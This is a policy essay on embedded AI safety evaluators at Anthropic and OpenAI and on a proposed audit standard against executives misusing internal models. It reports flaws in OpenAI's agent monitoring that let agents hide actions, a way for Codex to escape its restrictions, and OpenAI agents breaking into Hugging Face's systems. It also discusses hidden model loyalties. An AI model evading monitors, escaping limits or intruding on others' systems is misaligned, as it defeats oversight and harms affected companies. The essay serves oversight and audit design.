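These terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help the administrator in the example most.

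Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators. METR is in the highest, and evaluators in the other two will have fewer rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing a chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

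Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank examiner, METR has only the access the company agreed to give it.

### Accenture and the letter on independence

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work of testing Anthropic's models and safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

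On the same day more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, an evaluator should meet three conditions:

- No frontier AI company owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- It accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

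Accenture seems to fail the second condition. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, so Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation contract by offending Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this partnership conflicts with the letter. The partnership doesn't show that Faculty's evaluators will be lenient, but they will have to work harder to convince outsiders.

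METR comes closer to what the letter describes. It does not accept payment for assessing risks, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also says it takes no money from AI companies' executives, which is a useful rule when those executives may be the threat. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

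### OpenAI's four evaluators

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would also have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms at length, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarizes them.

| Evaluator | What it studies | Access | A notable limit |
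|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six researchers for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) that the company's own tests may have missed | Saved versions of the model and records of its behaviour from that run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
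| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, tests and results | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

METR's policy against payment applies here too, but it is less clear who pays the other three. Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI, according to thezvi.

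Apollo's rules on talking to staff are the most relevant to the administrator. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches an evaluator, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

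Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

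OpenAI has reasons to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators could take valuable information to a rival, and attackers could steal it from them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a credential for using models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company can reduce this risk by supervising devices and offices, as OpenAI did that summer, without choosing which employees may speak to evaluators.

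### Testing the monitors at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, tested the monitoring OpenAI uses, which is meant to catch misbehaviour by its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks largely by themselves). The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

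METR's researchers found a flaw in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions. They also found a way that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could in principle escape its restrictions and do anything the person running it was allowed to do. Two settings could turn off monitoring for new agents. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* gives an estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents using the company's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI was expanding the system during the review. It says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not checked the fixes.

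The review was about agents, but some of its findings would also apply to an executive. If a setting can turn off monitoring for an agent, an administrator with permission to change it could presumably do so at the chief executive's request. An evaluator who finds such a setting should ask who can change it and whether anyone else is told. The estimate of coverage is also useful, because a company that does not know how much of its traffic goes unmonitored is unlikely to notice when monitoring stops for one more user.

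OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose where OpenAI had redacted it, so readers couldn't tell whether the summary left out something embarrassing about management. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

An earlier investigation had similar difficulties. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI invited two METR staff and a Redwood researcher to investigate. They spent six days on site in total. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR (2026) also acknowledged editing its report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. Such comments can correct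 mistakes, but they also give a company a chance to soften criticism.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates models.

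Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three fired researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

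OpenAI denied this. In a statement on 9 October, it said that the researchers had broken clear policies, that the breach went beyond what their letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company does need to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a respected evaluator.

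But the dispute could discourage other employees whichever side is right. An administrator who wants to report the chief executive's order has to guess whether the logging settings count as sensitive information, knowing that a wrong guess could cost him his job. The three researchers warned that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. A clear rule would help, such as a promise that employees may tell an embedded evaluator anything about security controls, with a short list of exceptions. The company would also need someone outside management to decide whether an employee had broken it.

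### Whether an evaluator would find the account

None of OpenAI's four projects is about its leaders, and, as thezvi points out, none checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest in a second project, planned for early 2027, when it would learn how test results inform decisions to release models. Anthropic describes a broader role for evaluators. In ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the company says they can follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys models, and can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". Those could include the chief executive's decisions, although Anthropic does not mention misuse by leaders.

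If the company in the example gave an evaluator the same terms METR has at Anthropic, the administrator could mention the order to her over lunch. The evaluator might also be able to check the research cluster's computing use against the logged sessions. She could then publish any gap as a finding about the company's practices, and the chief executive could not veto it.

He could still obstruct her in some ways. He could say that the lawyers approved unlogged sessions for a confidential deal, and she could not read their advice because it is privileged. She also has the same access as the risk assessment teams, and that access may not let her see who changed the logging settings.

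Under terms like Apollo's, the administrator would probably not be on the approved list. The evaluator would have to involve the company before hearing his account in any detail, so the chief executive might learn of the complaint before the evaluator did. The evaluator could publish what the administrator told her only if the company confirmed it or she found other evidence.

Apollo will assess whether models have tried to undermine their developers' control while OpenAI's staff were using them. That work could still lead an evaluator to the account. It requires a fairly complete record of internal use, so a careful evaluator would look for missing sessions and might find that they belong to an executive. But Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, and might not include the chief executive's model.

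The evaluators may be better placed to find a secret loyalty, because they study the models themselves. But Apollo tests for behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions, and a chief executive who ordered the loyalty could claim that the developer intended it. An evaluator would need to compare the model's behaviour with the purposes that the board approved or the company published.

Neither company is legally required to keep its evaluators. Apollo's project at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's first one lasts six weeks, so a chief executive who disliked their questions could decline to renew the agreement without having to dismiss anyone.

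## What an audit standard for leadership misuse of frontier models would need

An embedded evaluator might find the chief executive's account, but only if the company's terms allow it and the executive does not let the agreement lapse. A standard for leadership misuse would set those terms in advance. No complete standard like this seems to exist yet, though published proposals contain many of its parts.

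### Who already names leaders as a threat

Forethought comes closest to an audit standard for leadership misuse, because it calls insiders, "especially senior executives", the most significant threat to the security of AI development. But it offers recommendations to developers, and an auditor would need more precise criteria for checking a company.

Other proposals use broader terms. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies could report on internal use in a way that satisfies California, New York and EU rules. It treats insiders and AI that misbehaves on its own as the two main threats. It describes insiders as "employees or contractors with privileged access", which may leave out a chief executive who works through an administrator, or a controlling founder who is not an employee. Anthropic's legislative proposal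 prioritizes biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make these worse. An executive could cause several of those harms, but the proposal does not list misuse by leaders as a separate category.

*A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes that a review body inside an AI company check how governments use the company's models, and it addresses what happens when the chief executive overrules that body. If he declines to act on a finding and the body stands by it, the company counts an override and reports the total to the staff concerned every year. A large enough majority of the body can also take its concerns to the board. The proposal leaves the final say with the chief executive and doesn't cover his own use of models, but an audit standard could adopt the count of overrides with very little effort.

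The table gives possible wording for a standard. Rules marked "inference" in the last column go beyond the published proposals, and nobody appears to have tried them at an AI company.

| Part | Possible rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Leaders may misuse a model themselves or through staff who believe the order is proper | Forethought names senior executives; the wording is inference |
| Scope | The audit covers all internal models, computing power, training changes and security exceptions, and leadership cannot narrow it | Brundage and colleagues for most of the coverage; the limit on leadership is inference |
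| Logs | Somebody outside the company holds a copy that no executive can alter | Brundage and colleagues for logs that reveal tampering; the outside copy is inference |
| Reconciliation | Every use of a model matches a log entry | Brundage and colleagues for tracking computing power; matching single sessions is inference |
| Assessor | Leadership cannot choose, pay or dismiss the assessor alone | Brundage and colleagues for payment; the rule on dismissal is inference |
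| Interviews | The assessor picks the staff and meets them without a manager | Brundage and colleagues for interviews; the method is inference |
| Findings | Independent directors and a supervisor hear before leadership does | Inference |
| Deadline and consequence | The company suspends the access within 24 hours and loses its certificate if it does not fix the problem | Brundage and colleagues for conclusions that lapse; the rest is inference |

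### A scope that leadership cannot narrow

Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and misses a more dangerous one. The obvious remedy is a list of every model in use inside the company. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that it include models without safeguards, models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and versions with extra skill in hacking or biology.

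According to the essay, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also appears to group such variants under the main model's name. This is a sensible way to shorten a public document, but an auditor with only the grouped list could miss the unguarded model in the example, because it would share an entry with a version that refuses dangerous requests. Each version without safeguards needs its own entry and its own list of users.

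The list would also go out of date quickly. Technical staff often fine-tune models, or train them a little further for some purpose, and Forethought points out that any such run could produce a model that ignores its intended rules. The assessor should therefore use the training system's records to identify new versions instead of waiting for a yearly list from management.

The standard should also cover security exceptions. One of Anthropic's *Previous goals*, which the company retired in October 2026, let its Responsible Scaling Officer permit temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit was complete. The goal stated that the officer "can (and usually will)" do so if the company finishes the audit within a "reasonable period of time". Staff may well need to use a model to study it, but a standard should replace "reasonable" with a number of days so that an assessor can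 more easily tell when an exception has lasted too long.

If management wants to remove a system from the scope, independent directors or a supervisor should decide, after hearing the assessor's view.

Executives could object that emergencies such as cyberattacks require quick action. Skipping an approval can save an hour, so the standard could let one person act at once if the access expires after, say, four hours and somebody independent reviews it the next day. The logs should keep running throughout, because switching them off saves the responders almost no time.

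### Logs, and the computing power behind them

Brundage and colleagues propose tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later change, for their highest assurance level. In one common design, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so deleting an entry creates a mismatch. This would expose deleted sessions, but not sessions that the system never recorded, because their absence would create no mismatch.

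The system should therefore immediately send a copy of each log entry, and a notice of any change to the logging settings, to a custodian outside the company. To protect secrets, the company could encrypt what users type and leave only the user's name, the time and the amount of computing power readable. Decrypting the rest could require two keys, one held by the company and one by an independent director. The chief executive's deal would stay confidential, but there would still be a record that he had used the model.

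Anthropic plans something partly similar by 1 January 2027. Its goal, called "eyes on everything", is to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. The public version of the goal does not mention leaders or specify who could change the records.

Logs also need something to check them against. Brundage and colleagues recommend "compute accounting", which means tracking computing power to verify that a company used it as it claims. In its simplest form:

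*unexplained use = total capacity − logged jobs − idle time − maintenance*

Suppose the research cluster has 1,000 chips. Over 30 days they provide 720,000 chip-hours. The logs account for 690,000, the chips were idle for 25,000, and maintenance took 3,000. That leaves 2,000 unexplained, or about 0.3%. A secret training run that used 100,000 chip-hours would stand out. But if the chief executive used eight chips for four hours, nobody would notice those 32 chip-hours in the total.

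An assessor looking for one person's use has to match individual records. The software that assigns chips to jobs keeps its own list of them, and each job should correspond to a logged session. A job without one would reveal the chief executive's use if he had started his own copy of the model. If he used a copy already running for a hundred researchers, his use would have no separate job, and the assessor would have to compare the number of answers the model produced with the number logged.

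Anthropic has built a tool that might make this possible. The company now digitally signs all text passing through its models internally, and has a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. The signing has already caught one harmless fault. Anthropic designed the system against attackers who tamper with models, but an assessor could use it to compare a count of signed answers with the logs, provided the administrator could not alter the count.

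Reconciliation is probably the least certain part of the standard. Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting technically challenging and expect auditors at lower levels to largely trust a company's figures. They think only their highest level, which is not yet feasible, would reveal fairly small hidden jobs. Matching jobs with sessions is less ambitious, and a company could begin with records it already has.

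### An assessor and staff whom leadership cannot silence

Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company pay the auditors at their third level and above. They want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who funds them and how to protect their independence.

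It will be hard to make assessors fully independent of the industry. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can threaten the auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could always stay below such a limit, because there are so few companies to audit. That makes the rule on dismissal more important. Leadership should be able to end the contract only with the consent of the independent directors, and only after the assessor has told the supervisor about any unfinished findings.

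The assessor should choose whom to interview from two lists, one of all staff and one of people with privileged access, and ask everyone interviewed the same question: has anyone in leadership asked you to skip a control? If the assessor interviews 40 people rather than only the administrator, the chief executive will have to guess who talked.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewards for staff who disclose computing power that the company has not accounted for. Rewards may attract false reports, so the assessor should pay only when other evidence confirms the claim.

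The law could protect the administrator as well. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes making it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own safety framework, so that existing whistleblower laws cover staff who report the lie. This would protect the administrator only if the company had promised to log all use of unguarded models, which is one reason for a standard to require that promise.

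Companies will object that this much access could lead to leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on site with monitored devices, limit the most sensitive material to a few team members, and run tests in an environment the company cannot observe. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"). In the example, the assessor could report that the logs are incomplete and that nobody has shown her an acceptable reason, without needing to read the privileged legal advice.

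Smaller companies have a stronger objection, which is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, one at the second level $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of yearly revenue for a company that makes $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois law, but 25% for a start-up that makes $20 million. The full standard should therefore apply only to companies with the most capable models. A start-up could still name its leaders in the threat statement, send a copy of its logs outside the company and list everyone who is exempt from a control.

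### Who receives a finding, and by when

It is not always clear who could act on a finding about a leader. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that at Google DeepMind it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". A company that adopted the standard would have to name such a body before the first audit and give it the power to suspend anyone's access.

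The assessor should send the finding to the independent directors and to a supervisor at the same time, because either might share the leader's aim. A founder may control the board, and a government may want the same unlogged access. Forethought recommends giving information about AI projects to several trusted groups, including legislators from all major parties. Delaney and colleagues would send details of safeguards against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, since a public description could help a malicious insider. That is a good reason to keep the details secret, but officials can bury a finding if nobody else knows it exists, so the company should at least publish the number of overrides and unresolved findings.

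The standard could take its deadlines from California's SB 53. Delaney and colleagues explain that the law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. After a finding about a leader, the company could have 24 hours to suspend the access and preserve the records, and 15 days to explain what happened.

The standard would need to set a consequence for missing a deadline. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when the conditions behind them change. A gap in the logs could count as such a change, and the company would lose its certificate until the independent directors confirmed the repair. Losing the certificate might worry customers and insurers, but a chief executive who wants an internal model for himself may not care about it. A supervisor would therefore also need the legal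 power to restrict the model's use.

Until a law provides that power, companies could adopt the rest voluntarily. The White House Accord's signatories are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Crowell & Moring note that the government's new "Super Intelligence Force" is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October 2026. Either group could take up leadership misuse, though the one-page Accord does not require anyone to do so.

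### A test with a scripted order

All these rules could exist on paper while the administrator still did whatever the chief executive asked. A company could test for this by having the chief executive give an improper order. The closest published idea is Forethought's proposal for a team of testers, which it calls "system-level stress-testing". That proposal does not specify an order from an executive, a number of attempts or a time limit for reporting, so the design below is inference.

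| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Consent | The independent directors or a supervisor approve the test in writing, and the chief executive agrees to take part |
| Notice | Staff know that the company runs such tests, but not when |
| Leader of the test | A member of the assessor's team, who can stop it at any time |
| Choice of person | The test leader draws an administrator at random from the system's own list and gives the chief executive the name minutes before the order |
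| Setting | A separate copy of the cluster that looks real but holds a harmless model, with a second set of logs that the administrator cannot reach |
| Order | The chief executive asks for access to the unguarded model and for his sessions to stay out of the logs |
| Pressure | He may repeat the order once and answer questions from the script, but may not threaten the administrator or offer a reward |
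| End | After 24 hours, or sooner if the administrator creates the access or the report arrives |

Naming the administrator late prevents the chief executive from warning them or picking a stubborn one. Only the chief executive, the test leader and one director should know that a test is under way, because it also measures what the hotline staff and the other directors do with a report.

A trial passes if nobody creates unlogged access, even briefly, and a report reaches an independent director or the supervisor within 24 hours. If an administrator refuses but tells nobody, the trial fails, because the chief executive could ask someone else. If the administrator tries to obey but the system blocks him and alerts the directors, the trial passes. The assessor should record this kind of pass separately, because a future administrator might have more rights.

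The escalation time runs from the end of the first order until a director or the supervisor reads the report. The assessor should also note each person who handled the report. If the administrator told the head of security within ten minutes and the report then sat in her inbox for two days, training administrators would not fix the delay.

Some trials should use an unusual but legitimate order, such as a request for urgent access with full logs and a second approver. Staff who refuse these orders too have learned to distrust every request from the chief executive and could slow the company down in a real emergency.

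The company must protect the administrator whatever he does:

- The test leader explains the test to him as soon as it ends.
- The report uses a code instead of his name, and the company may neither punish nor reward him for the result.
- For two years, an independent director must approve any dismissal, demotion or pay cut that affects him.
- Staff can leave the pool in advance without giving a reason. The assessor reports how many did, because the people who leave may be those most likely to obey.

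### How many trials it takes

Suppose that the true failure rate is *p*, so that each trial has a chance of 1 − *p* of passing. The chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To exclude a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, which gives:

*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)*

For a failure rate of 10%, the formula gives 28.4, so the company needs 29 trials. If one order in ten succeeded, the company would have less than a 5% chance of seeing 29 passes in a row.

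| Trials, all passed | Failure rate that the result excludes with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% or more |
| 10 | 26% or more |
| 29 | 10% or more |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |

A company that runs three trials and passes them all has therefore learned very little, because its staff might still obey more than half of such orders. A single failure is much more informative, because it proves that an order can succeed. It also raises the number of trials needed to rule out an obedience rate of 5% from 59 to 93.

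The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and at a real company they would not be. Administrators in one team share a manager, a set of habits and a view of how dangerous it is to say no. Survey statisticians adjust for this with a standard formula:

*effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Here *m* is the number of trials in each team and *r* is how similar the results within a team are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose a company runs 60 trials, ten in each of six teams, and *r* is 0.5. Those 60 trials provide as much information as about 11 independent ones, which can exclude only failure rates of about 24% or more.

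Rumours weaken the result further, because staff who hear that tests are going on this week will be more careful than usual, and the trials will overstate how well they normally do. It does less harm if staff always suspect that an improper order might be a test, because the administrator would suspect the same of a real one. The company should therefore run the trials at random times throughout the year.

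Few companies could run 299 trials in any case. If only 20 people can change the logging settings, the assessor would have to test each of them about 15 times, and they would soon recognize the tests. The test can reveal a serious problem at a company, but it cannot show that staff would refuse 99 orders out of 100, and an assessor should not claim that it does.

### The chief executive's account under the standard

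Suppose the company has adopted the whole standard, and the chief executive gives his real order at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday. The administrator needs a second approver, but assume both obey. The change to the logging settings sends a notice to the outside custodian within minutes. On Wednesday morning, the reconciliation shows a computing job with no matching session. The assessor asks the administrator about it, and he can answer without being fired. By Wednesday afternoon, the independent directors and the supervisor have the finding, and the company has suspended the account.

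The chief executive then says he was working on a confidential deal. The directors can believe him and offer him sessions whose contents engineers cannot read.

The audit would still miss some kinds of misuse. An executive could ask a researcher with proper access to use the model for him, and the logs would show only the researcher. Twitter's logs probably showed only its staff when they ran searches on behalf of journalists. The interviews might reveal the executive's request, but the reconciliation would not.

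He could also use the model openly for a bad purpose. Forethought notes that some steps towards seizing power look like lawful work, such as lobbying, and that a pattern may appear only over many sessions. It recommends reviewing the logs with the user's role in mind. That works for an engineer who suddenly asks about military procurement, but less well for a chief executive, who largely defines his own job.

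The standard also would not reliably find a secret loyalty in a finished model, because that requires an alignment audit. Reconciliation covers only the computers the assessor knows about. If the chief executive, the directors and the supervisor all wanted the same thing, the main protections left would be the published count of overrides and staff willing to speak.

That protection would weaken if AI agents took over the administrator's work. Forethought recommends training such agents to refuse to help anyone get around security. A company could give an agent the scripted order 299 times in an afternoon, far more often than it could test a person. But the result would apply only to the kinds of order the testers had thought of, and an agent that recognized the test might behave better than usual. The chief executive could also order staff to retrain the agent to obey him, which is one more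 reason to keep training changes in the audit's scope.
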